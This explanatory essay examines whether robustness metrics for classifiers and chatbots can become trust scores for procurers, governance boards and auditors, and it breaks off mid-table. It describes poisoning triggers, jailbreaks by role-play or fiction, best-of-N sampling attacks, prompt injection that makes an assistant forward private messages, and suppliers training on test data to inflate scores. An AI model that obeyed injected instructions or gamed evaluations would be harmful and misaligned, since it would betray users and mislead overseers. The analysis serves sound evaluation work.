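# Can robustness metrics for machine learning give non-technical decision makers usable trust scores?

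## Trust scores, their users and the argument behind them

A machine learning system can fail because its designers made mistakes or because someone attacked it. Research on attacks has produced many measurements, such as how much accuracy an image classifier keeps when testers tamper with its pictures, what share of their goals testers achieve against a chatbot, and how much money and time a successful attack takes. These all measure *robustness*, the degree to which a system keeps behaving as intended when someone or something disturbs its inputs.

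The people who buy, approve and inspect AI systems seldom have the training to read such figures. Many of them would prefer a *trust score*: a number, grade or label that indicates how far they can rely on a system. Researchers have proposed some. *Fostering Trust and Quantifying Value of AI and ML* (2024), for instance, takes seven categories of trustworthiness from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only one of which is security, and suggests metrics in each from which an organisation could compute a single score. Whether robustness measurements can support a score that non-specialists can safely use depends partly on who reads it and what they have to decide.

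### Three readers and their decisions

Procurers have to choose between products, and *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) describes how they do so, based on interviews with 19 employees of seven cities. One procurement specialist described a past technology purchase in which ten city employees each gave every supplier a mark from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to discuss the marks and pick three suppliers for a live demonstration. A robustness figure would be easy to add to such a score sheet but harder to interpret. A privacy specialist whose department already asked suppliers for performance metrics was unsure how to judge the answers: "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" She and several other interviewees wanted clear thresholds, and some wanted an outside body to vet products for them. Suppliers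 also tested on their own private data, which made their results hard to compare. The sample leaned towards large cities, and employees of smaller ones knew of fewer places to get help, so the difficulty is probably more common than the interviews suggest.

Much of the buying never reaches a committee. In some of the cities, employees could choose free or cheap AI tools themselves if the price was below the threshold for formal procurement. A simple label might well have the most influence on these choices, because no specialist checks what it is based on.

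A governance body decides whether a system may go into use and whether it may stay in use. In 2025, memorandum M-25-21 from OMB, the White House's Office of Management and Budget, required large US federal agencies to convene an AI governance board chaired at deputy secretary level, with members from security, budget, legal, privacy and civil rights offices. Agencies had to follow stricter rules for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Each such use needed an independent review before an official accepted the risk, and the agency had to "safely discontinue use" if a system did not meet the minimum practices. A board cannot rely on comparing products, as a procurer can, because it may have only one to assess and even the best one available may be unfit for the job.

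*Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed copies of the AI FactSheet, which an auditor of public-sector AI might use as a starting point for checking suppliers' claims. The FactSheet is a form with 23 open questions that the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks suppliers to fill in. Twenty-one of the 39 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so an outsider could not simply repeat one. Some suppliers could not have answered fully, because they build on another company's model and cannot see its training data or inner workings.

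Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often fall back on certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO standards, which give some assurance about an organisation's practices but much less about how its model behaves. They advised the coalition not to base a quality certification on suppliers' answers alone, and suggested combining documents with independent audits, pilots and tests. A bare score is close to useless to an auditor, who needs the test conditions, the product version and the rules for counting a success. Simple scores leave out these details to make them easier for procurers to use.

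### What attackers do

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal: to stop a system working, to make it produce wrong or harmful results, to extract private information, or to use it for something its owner forbids. The attacker's method also matters, because a defence against one method may do nothing against another.

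The oldest line of research concerns altered inputs. An attacker changes an image, sound or text, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model classifies it wrongly. For example, a model may classify an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes some of the data used to train the model. A poisoned model may behave normally until a chosen word or pattern in the input triggers the behaviour the attacker wanted. Extraction attacks use carefully chosen queries to recover private training data or details of the model itself.

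Two further kinds of attack mainly affect systems built on large language models. A *jailbreak* is user input meant to get a model past its safety restrictions, for instance by asking it to play a character or by putting a forbidden request into code. *Prompt injection* changes what a model does by placing instructions in its input, often through outside content such as a web page or an email. It works because these models receive data and instructions through the same channel. It often harms the ordinary user, whose assistant might forward private messages to a stranger after reading an email that contains such instructions.

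Any test result therefore applies to a particular *threat model*, a description of who the attacker is and what aim, knowledge, access and resources they have. A system that holds up against strangers typing into a chat window may do badly against someone who has its source code or can edit the pages it reads.

### Robustness, risk and trust

A trust score has to distinguish between ideas that everyday talk about "secure" or "trustworthy" AI mixes together, such as vulnerability and robustness. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attack can exploit, while robustness is how well the system withstands a range of attacks. Blocking one well-known jailbreak phrase, for example, removes a vulnerability but barely changes robustness if many rewordings still work.

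*Attack risk* is how likely attacks on a system in use are to succeed, combined with the harm they would do. An image classifier that any altered picture can fool has a serious vulnerability, but the attack risk may be small if it runs on an isolated machine and only trusted staff supply the pictures. Attack risk can also differ when robustness is the same. A classifier with the same test results could do far more harm reading road signs for a car than sorting holiday photographs. Vassilev and colleagues link the two ideas closely, writing that robustness is "gauged by risk", which includes the severity of the outcome. For a trust score it is better to separate them, since testers can measure a good deal of robustness in a laboratory but almost none of the harm.

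*Trustworthiness* is broader still and covers the properties of a system that would justify relying on it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics, one of which is being secure and resilient. A trustworthy system should also work accurately and consistently, avoid endangering people, protect privacy and keep harmful bias in check, and people should be able to see how it works, make sense of its results and hold someone to account for them. A system can have some of these characteristics and lack others, and NIST's examples include "highly secure but unfair systems". A tool that screens benefit claims, for instance, might be impossible for outsiders to manipulate but wrongly turn down eligible people from one neighbourhood. Nobody should rely on that tool, even though its robustness is excellent and its attack risk is low. Conversely, a system with a known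 vulnerability may still deserve reliance if its operator has closed off every route to that vulnerability.

Vassilev and colleagues report that optimising a system for robustness against attack may make it less accurate and less fair. A system's robustness score can therefore rise while its trustworthiness falls.

Finally, *trust* is an attitude people hold. In *Trust in AI*, a review of 329 papers, Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) adopt a definition based on people's willingness to accept AI and believe its suggestions and decisions. They distinguish this attitude from the system's reliability, and warn that the wrong level of trust leads people to misuse a technology or fail to use a helpful one. A polished sales demonstration can raise trust without changing the product's robustness, vulnerabilities, attack risk or trustworthiness. The city interviews suggest that this is a real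 risk. Sales representatives strongly influenced what staff believed about AI products, and one team bought a chatbot service without discussing whether it might give residents false information.

A trust score changes how much people rely on a system. It helps only when it brings their reliance closer to what the system deserves. A score based only on attack tests should probably have a narrower name, because it gives evidence about only part of one item on NIST's list of trustworthy AI characteristics.

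### Two enquiry assistants

Suppose a city is comparing two AI assistants for answering residents' enquiries. Both suppliers report an *attack success rate*, the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved in a test. Supplier A reports 4% with one attempt per goal, and Supplier B reports 9% with ten attempts per goal. A's product can change residents' records, while B's can only read public pages.

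The 4% and 9% cannot be compared directly, because B's testers had ten tries at every goal and A's had one. A successful attack on A's product could also alter records that B's product cannot change. A busy committee might still judge only by the score sheet, where 4% looks better than 9%. A council member who sees only a grade for each product would not know about either difference.

### Six premises

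How organisations should make decisions in light of the evidence on attacks is a question that Vassilev and colleagues "deliberately" leave aside. They also decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable, because that depends so heavily on the use. A trust score answers both questions in practice, whether or not its makers intend it to. For a decision maker to be justified in acting on one, the following would have to be true:

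1. The figure measures the property it names. Someone has to decide which responses count as successful attacks, and a careless judge can move the rate without any change in the product. Comparison brings further trouble. Vassilev and colleagues describe results on defences against altered inputs and poisoning as "routinely incomparable", because researchers do not work from the same assumptions and methods.

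2. The result holds against attackers who adapt. Real attackers can study a defence and design around it. New defences often look powerful and then fail against attacks that their inventors did not foresee, and current evaluations may miss weaknesses open to people with more time, money or luck. There is a theoretical limit as well: if a language model has any probability at all of some unwanted behaviour, prompts exist that will trigger it. Testing can still make attacks harder and put off many attackers, but a clean result is no proof of safety.

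3. Analysts can turn the result into attack risk for the deployed system, meaning the model together with its filters, tools, permissions, data, users and human oversight. Suppliers often build products on somebody else's model, and a test of that model alone leaves out most of this list.

4. Combining measures keeps what the decision needs. If one defence gives better robustness and another better accuracy, nobody can call either an improvement on the other without deciding how much each property matters. A composite score makes that decision through its weights, and the reader may never learn what the weights were.

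5. Readers decide better with the score than without it. City staff plainly want thresholds and certificates, though wanting a tool is poor evidence that it improves decisions. The best case for scores lies in the alternative. Few procurers without a score would sit down to a careful technical review; many would rely on a demonstration, a general security certificate or the price. A fairly crude score might beat that.

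6. The score stays accurate over time and when suppliers try to score well. An evaluation describes a model at one moment, and new attacks, further training or added capabilities can overtake it. Suppliers have their own reasons to present good numbers: some of those whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed saw the FactSheet as a chance to win attention from buyers. OMB told agencies to check that suppliers had not trained their systems on known test data, which can make a system look accurate in tests and work worse in use.

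An argument that depends on six premises can be much less certain than any one of them. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be about 53% (0.9^6). The premises are not really independent. A defence that fails once an attacker studies it also tends to produce a score that goes out of date, so the failures may cluster and the true figure could be higher. Even so, strong evidence for one or two premises, which is what most technical papers offer, is not enough to reach a decision, because the doubts about the others still combine.

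The three readers also need different things from the list. A procurer comparing two products for the same job, with the same permissions and users, needs only a correct ranking, not an estimate of absolute risk. The city in the example needs more than a ranking because its two products differ in what they can do. A governance body that has to approve or stop a single system needs to know the level of risk and when it changes. An auditor has the easiest task in one respect, because an auditor can show, without knowing the right score, that a score does not follow from its evidence.

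## Robustness measures for classifiers

The first premise, that the figure measures the property it names, is most likely to be true for classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. Face matching software, for example, decides whether two photographs show the same person, and a fraud filter decides whether a payment is fraudulent. Test inputs come with correct answers, so testers don't have to judge whether an attack succeeded, as they do with chatbots. Even so, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) surveyed 380 papers in *A.I. Robustness* and found that the concept of robustness was "ill-defined" across the field.

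Any robustness figure needs a rule for what counts as a small change. A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the colour values of an image, and testers limit how much an attacker may change those numbers. Tocchetti and colleagues describe three common distances for measuring the change. L0 counts how many numbers changed, L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered lists, and L∞ is the largest change to any single number. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a lot, while faint noise changes all of them slightly, so a classifier can do well by one distance and badly by another.

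### Three measures

*Accuracy under attack* is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may change each one up to a limit ε:

A(ε) = (number of inputs x for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) / (number of inputs)

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 photographs right without an attack. An attacker then makes a change, called a *perturbation*, to each photograph, and the classifier fails on 200 of those 900. The attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255, a limit that researchers write as L∞ = 8/255. Accuracy under attack is 700/1,000, or 70%. Some testers count only the photographs the classifier originally got right, which gives 700/900, or 78%. The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, a guide for users of an attack-testing toolkit, calls the first figure "robust" performance and the second "adversarial"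 performance, but a vendor might use either word for either figure in a sales brochure.

The *minimum perturbation* is the size of the smallest change that alters the answer for one input:

r(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

If a classifier has a straight boundary, an exact formula gives an input's distance from it. Suppose a fraud filter computes 3a + 4b − 10 from two features of a payment and flags the payment if the result is above zero. A payment with a = 2 and b = 3 scores 8. Its L2 distance from the boundary is 8 / √(3² + 4²) = 1.6, so a fraudster has to move it at least 1.6 units to get it through. Neural networks have far more complicated boundaries, so testers usually search for the smallest change by running an attack with larger and larger perturbations until the classification changes.

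The *certified radius* is a distance within which a proof rules out any change of answer. One way to obtain it for large networks is *randomised smoothing*, which replaces a single classification with a vote. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the result of the vote, where

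R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is the probability that the classifier assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and p₂ is the same probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For the proof, Cohen and colleagues considered all the classifiers that would produce the same vote and worked out which one an attacker could overturn most easily. If an attack cannot change that classifier's answer, it cannot change the real one's either.

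With two classes, p₂ = 1 − p₁, so the formula simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁). If σ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.90, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. An attacker limited to that radius could change one pixel by about 82 of its 255 steps, or a hundred pixels by about 8 steps each.

Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, classifies 10,000 noisy copies of each image, accepts a 0.1% risk of error, and issues no certificate if the cautious estimate of p₁ falls below one half. Sampling also limits the radius testers can certify. Even if all 10,000 copies got the same answer, the cautious estimate would be about 99.93%, which gives a radius of about 0.80 at σ = 0.25.

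### Failed attacks and proofs

The definition of accuracy under attack covers every change within the limit, but a test covers only the changes that the attack tries. A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, but an attack may fail only because it was a poor one. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore an optimistic estimate, and so is a minimum perturbation found by attacking.

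A tester who runs only a quick attack can overestimate a classifier's robustness. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Umeå University in Sweden, includes results for two standard attacks on the same undefended classifier of handwritten digits, each on 100 images. At a limit of 0.1, the classifier's accuracy was 91% under a quick attack that takes a single step and 55% under a slower one that takes many small steps. At a limit of 0.3, the accuracies were 40% and zero.

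Even with better attacks, a classifier's measured robustness still depends on which attack is used. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks that may change only a few pixels, and the share of images that withstand them differs from attack to attack, even at the same pixel limit. It also compares two strong attacks and reports how many images only one of them caused the classifier to get wrong, which is a reason to combine the results of several attacks before reporting a figure.

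Unlike attack tests, certificates tend to understate robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that network intrusion detectors withstood a fixed attack on 91% to 100% of inputs, while certified accuracy was 59% to 82%. Part of the gap arises because the first range excludes inputs that the detector misclassified before any attack, while the second counts them as failures. The rest reflects uncertainty about inputs that have neither a proof of safety nor a known successful attack.

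The guarantee is also narrower than it sounds. It applies only to the smoothed system, so if a supplier certifies the vote but sells the faster single classification, the guarantee doesn't cover the product sold. A certificate for one input means that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. The guarantee also covers only changes within the stated distance. Shifting every colour value of a 32 × 32 pixel image by 8 steps gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than five times the radius of 0.32 in the example above.

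Researchers disagree about how much such proofs are worth. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends them as a way to end the cycle in which each new defence falls to a new attack, and treats resistance to small perturbations as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that talk of "guaranteed" robustness may itself create security risks through the expectations it gives users. Both could be right, since a classifier that can be fooled by a change of a few colour steps is a poor choice for a border gate, but a certificate against such changes gives no evidence of how the classifier will handle a traveller wearing a mask.

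### CLEVER and masked gradients

Most strong attacks on neural networks follow the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the classifier's error. In *gradient masking*, the gradient is zero or misleading, so these attacks fail even though harmful changes still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the defences presented at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, relied on gradient masking.

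A measure that needed no attack might avoid the problem, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proposed one called CLEVER. It estimates a lower bound on the minimum perturbation, meaning a distance within which no harmful change should exist. The calculation starts from the classifier's lead, the gap between its output for the chosen class and its output for a rival class. It divides the lead by the steepest rate at which the lead can shrink anywhere nearby:

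CLEVER score = lead / steepest slope (up to a preset maximum)

If the lead is 2 and the steepest slope is 5 per unit of distance, no change smaller than 0.4 could eliminate the lead. This reasoning is sound if 5 is in fact the steepest slope. Nobody can check the slope at every point, so the software measures it at random nearby points, keeps the steepest value from each batch, and fits a statistical distribution for extreme values to estimate the maximum slope.

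Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and built a counterexample. In it, a fragile network first rounds each input value to one of 255 levels. The network works as before and is about as easy to fool, but its output now changes only in jumps and is flat between them. The slope is zero at practically every random point, so the estimated steepest slope is also zero and the fragile network gets the maximum score.

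CLEVER's designers had limited it to functions whose slope never exceeds some fixed value, which rules out a staircase function. Goodfellow responded by replacing the vertical jumps with very steep ramps. The new function meets this condition, but random sampling will almost never land on a ramp. Ordinary computer arithmetic can have a similar effect because it rounds very small slopes to zero. The software gives no warning in either case, so a user who sees a good score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the measurement failed.

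*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the designers' reply, appeared six months later. It pointed out that CLEVER uses the network's raw outputs, which avoids one common cause of vanishing slopes, and that its user is meant to have full access to the model. Such a user can see the rounding step and skip it when calculating slopes. The designers tested this on a 121-layer image network, using 100 images and two masking steps (coarser colours and JPEG compression). For the class the network ranked second, the average score was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with compression. Masking no longer raised the score, and all three averages were below the 0.206 that a strong attack needed.

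This answers the staircase example but only part of the argument. The remedy works when the evaluator knows which step does the masking and can replace it with something close to harmless. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that, in practice, people find masking by first suspecting it and then designing a special attack, which is slow and often far from obvious. Masking can also arise by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), some networks trained to read ballots gave such confident outputs that computer rounding reduced their gradients to zero, and they falsely appeared robust to standard attacks until the researchers changed the attack's objective. CLEVER might have handled that case because it uses the raw outputs, but the reply gives it no general way to detect masking.

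Weng and colleagues' own results give a further reason for doubt. They compared the original score with a refined version on a small network and found similar averages, but on individual images the higher score exceeded the lower by 44% to 77% on average. CLEVER may be useful to engineers who know their model well. As a number for procurers, it fails the first premise because a high score can result from either robustness or a faulty measurement.

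### RobustBench and certified accuracy in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It guards against weak testing by running the same attacks on every entry, with the same limit on how much they can change an image. Its maintainers also accept results from attacks that outsiders design for a particular entry.

Scores have risen slowly. On the main test, which uses small photographs in ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and a limit of 8/255, a leading entry from 2020 kept 65.87% accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 models in that category, none published after 2024, and the best kept 75.28%. That model uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which also reports results for an attack made with full knowledge of how the method works. Most of the method's improvement survived, but that test used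 a much smaller network than the leading model.

| Test images and limit | Models | Mean accuracy, no attack | Mean accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ = 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 = 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), L∞ = 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), L∞ = 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

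The last column of these figures from Bunzel shows that robust models are less accurate on unaltered images, a drawback that robustness papers usually leave out. The leading robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, about six percentage points less than the best ordinary model. The robust models' older designs explain part of the average gap, but it is still 7.6 percentage points on the main test when they are compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. A buyer would get this lower accuracy in everyday use, even if the system were rarely attacked.

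Good results against one kind of change carry over poorly to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard and found an average gap of 23.5 points when it counted the worst result across several kinds of change.

Certified accuracy is lower than ordinary accuracy and drops quickly as the radius grows. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. The extra noise needed for the larger radius also cut ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. By April 2026, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) had raised certified accuracy above that of standard smoothing and made certification nearly ten times faster. One of the stronger earlier methods in its comparison certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at 3.0, with distance measured as the sum of all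 changes. Faster certification makes the method more practical, but a supplier can still report a higher figure by choosing a smaller radius.

### Expected viable performance

All these figures depend on a limit that somebody picked. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, suggest measuring accuracy at many limits and ignoring any result too poor to be useful. Their example is software that reads handwriting on mail, which might save money until its error rate passes 5% and cost money after that. They plot accuracy against perturbation size and take the area under the curve up to the point D where accuracy first drops below a chosen threshold τ:

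EVP = ∫ a(δ) dδ, from δ = 0 to D

Here a(δ) is the accuracy at perturbation size δ. Two hypothetical classifiers both have 70% accuracy under attack when the perturbation limit is 2. The first starts at 90% and loses 10 percentage points per unit of perturbation, while the second starts at 76% and loses 3. With a threshold of 70%, the first has the higher EVP, at 1.60 compared with 1.46. If the threshold is lowered to 65%, the second has the higher EVP, at 2.59 compared with 1.94.

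The measure therefore accounts for the buyer's needs, unlike a single accuracy figure, but the buyer has to supply the threshold. McCoppin and colleagues offer statistical defaults for people who have none, such as 25% accuracy for ten classes, but hardly any office could use a system that is wrong 75% of the time. EVP also takes more computing, and it overstates robustness if the attack used to produce the curve is too weak.

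### The Umeå experiments

Meyers criticises these metrics much more broadly, writing that "common robustness metrics are poor indicators of real-world adversarial performance". The claim rests on a 2023 study with Tommy Löfstedt and Erik Elmroth, which the thesis reprints. They tested hundreds of combinations of eight attacks and eight families of defence, such as added noise, smoothing and rounded outputs, on classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured ordinary accuracy on 10,000 images and attacked 100 in each setting.

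No defence helped against every attack. On the photographs, six of the eight attacks could fool the classifiers more than half the time. The team then divided the number of wrong answers by computing time to get failures per second, and compared the result with industrial safety standards. For systems used on demand whose failure could kill someone, even the loosest level the team lists allows fewer than one failure in 100,000 seconds. The team estimated that the true rate lies between one failure in 10,000 seconds, based on unaltered images, and a worst case of roughly 0.1 failures per second for digits and 100 per second for photographs. Even the lowest estimate is at least ten times the limit.

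These results are good evidence that ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy under attack, and that success against one attack is a poor predictor of success against another. They are weak evidence about the real world because the study included no deployed system and no record of actual attacks, so it could not check whether products with better laboratory figures suffer less from attacks. Failures per second is also an awkward unit, because a faster computer produces more failures per second from the same classifier. The study attributes most of the defences' small gains to the extra time they took.

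### Reading "70% accuracy under attack"

Suppose a supplier of face matching software reports 70% accuracy under attack at a limit of 8/255. For the other 30% of the test images, either the software was wrong on the unaltered image or the tester found a change within the limit that led to a wrong answer. A procurer can treat 30% as the minimum failure rate on those test images, because a stronger attack could push the 70% down but not up. Sampling error adds uncertainty of about 3 points either way with 1,000 test images and 9 with 100.

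Decision makers can use robust accuracy to rank two products if both suppliers used the same images, distance measure, perturbation limit, attacks and counting rule. Without those details, they can't tell whether a score is excellent or mediocre. On the RobustBench tests of small photographs, for example, 70% would be close to the record with a perturbation limit of L∞ = 8/255 but below average with a limit of L2 = 0.5.

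The procurer cannot conclude that 70% of attacks will fail, because attackers choose their photographs and can try again. If each picture had an independent 30% chance of working, someone with ten pictures would have a 97% chance of at least one success. Attackers can also exceed the limit, since wearing glasses or make-up in front of a camera can change colours by far more than 8 steps.

A single limit on how far an input can change may mean very little for a fraud filter, because it treats different kinds of change alike. A fraudster can pick any purchase amount but cannot make a new account ten years old. Someone buying the filter would learn more if the supplier listed what the simulated fraudster was allowed to change, and by how much.

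## Attack success rates and when they can be compared

Chatbot tests, unlike classifier tests, have no answer key. A chatbot may respond to a forbidden request with a refusal, working instructions, a joke or nonsense, and someone has to decide which of these count as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on *red teaming*, the practice of testing a system by attacking it. Sixty-six reported an attack success rate. Only five worked out their own definition of a harmful response, and 23 gave none.

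People use attack success rates to compare products and attacks, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that the evidence often does not support these comparisons. Its framework comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as how democratic a country is.

### What an attack success rate estimates

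If 65% of the patients in a trial survive for three years on a new drug, doctors treat the figure as an estimate for future patients. An attack success rate is an estimate too, because testers try a few hundred requests and want to know how often attacks would succeed beyond that sample. Chouldechova and colleagues define the quantity being estimated by three choices:

- the *success criteria*, an exact rule for which responses count as undesirable
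- the *distribution of goals*, meaning what attackers might ask for and how often
- the *conditions*, such as the attacker's access, resources and number of attempts

In practice, a test uses a judge in place of the success criteria and a list of requests in place of the distribution of goals, and either can be a poor substitute.

Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet both of the following requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this requirement, however many patients the trial enrolled. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately estimates the quantity it is meant to measure. A tester who defined a harmful response as one containing the word "hibiscus" could measure the rate of such responses perfectly, but it would not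 be a valid measure of harm.

Using the same test on both systems does not guarantee a fair comparison, because one developer may have trained its model on the test questions. A fair comparison can also use different tests. A fair test of toxic speech in Canada, for example, would need different wording in English and French.

### Repeated attempts

An attack success rate is usually a share of goals, not of attempts, and many testers count a goal as achieved if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

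P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1%, the result is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for a hundred and 98% for 392.

In 2023 Huang and colleagues proposed a jailbreak that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, compared with 31% for an established attack that adds a computed string of characters to the request. For their own method, they generated 392 responses to each request and had a scoring model pick the most promising one for the judge. For the older attack, they generated only one response. The two figures therefore measure different things, and Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that they don't justify calling the new method more effective.

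They also reran the experiment with 49 responses at each randomness setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose as randomness increased. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others that had almost never worked a small chance on each attempt, which made at least one success in 49 attempts more likely.

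A fair trial of a jailbreak should include a control group, in which testers repeat the plain request as often as they try the jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, but they made about 50 attempts per goal with each jailbreak and only one with the plain request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their study, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each, at a setting that made its output very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Most of the jailbreaks in the first study had scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, although they expected the two judges to agree on most responses.

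The 83% figure may be too high. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain requests to the same model 100 times each at an ordinary setting. The measured success rate was 100% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, 80% with the classifier that Chouldechova and colleagues had used, and 50% with a language model given stricter instructions. One of the researchers read the responses and arrived at about 42%, because some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The model had refused all 50 requests when asked once, so even 42% is a large increase.

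The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewords the request with one that hides it in a science-fiction story. The rewording attack succeeded 64% of the time and the story attack 32% when rewording could produce up to 25 responses and the story only one. When each could produce at most five, the story attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewording attack 16%. The new limit also left the rewording attack with fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

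Real attackers can vary their method as well as repeat it. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran nine versions of one attack against a small open model. The best version succeeded on 69% of requests and the average version on 40%, but at least one version succeeded on 88%. They recommend publishing all three figures. The 88% figure matters most to a defender, because an attacker can try all nine versions.

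### Converting the two assistants' rates

The city choosing between two enquiry assistants has a figure of 4% with one attempt per goal for Supplier A and 9% with ten attempts for Supplier B. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the formula would put them on the same scale:

- B's chance per attempt: 1 − (1 − 0.09)^(1/10) ≈ 0.9%
- A's rate over ten attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.04)^10 ≈ 34%

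On this assumption A's product is about four times as easy to attack as B's, although its figure looks better on the score sheet.

The assumption is almost certainly wrong, because some goals are much easier to achieve than others. Suppose that 4% of the goals always succeed against A's product and the rest never do. A's rate would then be 4% after both one attempt and ten, which is better than B's 9%. A's true ten-attempt rate could be anywhere between 4% and 34%, depending on how much the chance of success varies between goals. Attackers who learn from their failures could push it above 34%. The city therefore cannot tell from these rates which product resists attacks better.

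Published results fall within this kind of range. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt on every goal had the same chance of success, the figures would have been 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The formula is therefore fairly close for ten attempts but far too pessimistic for a hundred, by which time most of the remaining goals are hard.

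Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better conversion. They assume that the chances for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the success rate is then approximately

1 − C × N^(−α)

Testers estimate C and α by trying each request a limited number of times. When more of the requests have almost no chance of success, α is smaller and the rate climbs more slowly. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts on each of 159 requests to predict the rate for 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each request separately gave underestimates, with an average error of 12.04 points, because any request that failed all 100 times gets an estimated success chance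 of zero. They also found an attack that did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

None of this makes Supplier A's figure comparable, because a test with one attempt per goal cannot show how much the chance of success varies between goals. The city would have to ask A for a new test with ten attempts per goal.

### Judges that make mistakes

Even when the number of attempts is the same, the judge may be wrong about individual responses. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share a of all responses, so they contribute TPR × a to the reported figure. Failed attacks make up the remaining 1 − a and contribute FPR × (1 − a). For tests with one attempt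 per goal,

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally vulnerable, each with a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from either system, but it makes different kinds of mistakes:

| | TPR | FPR | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
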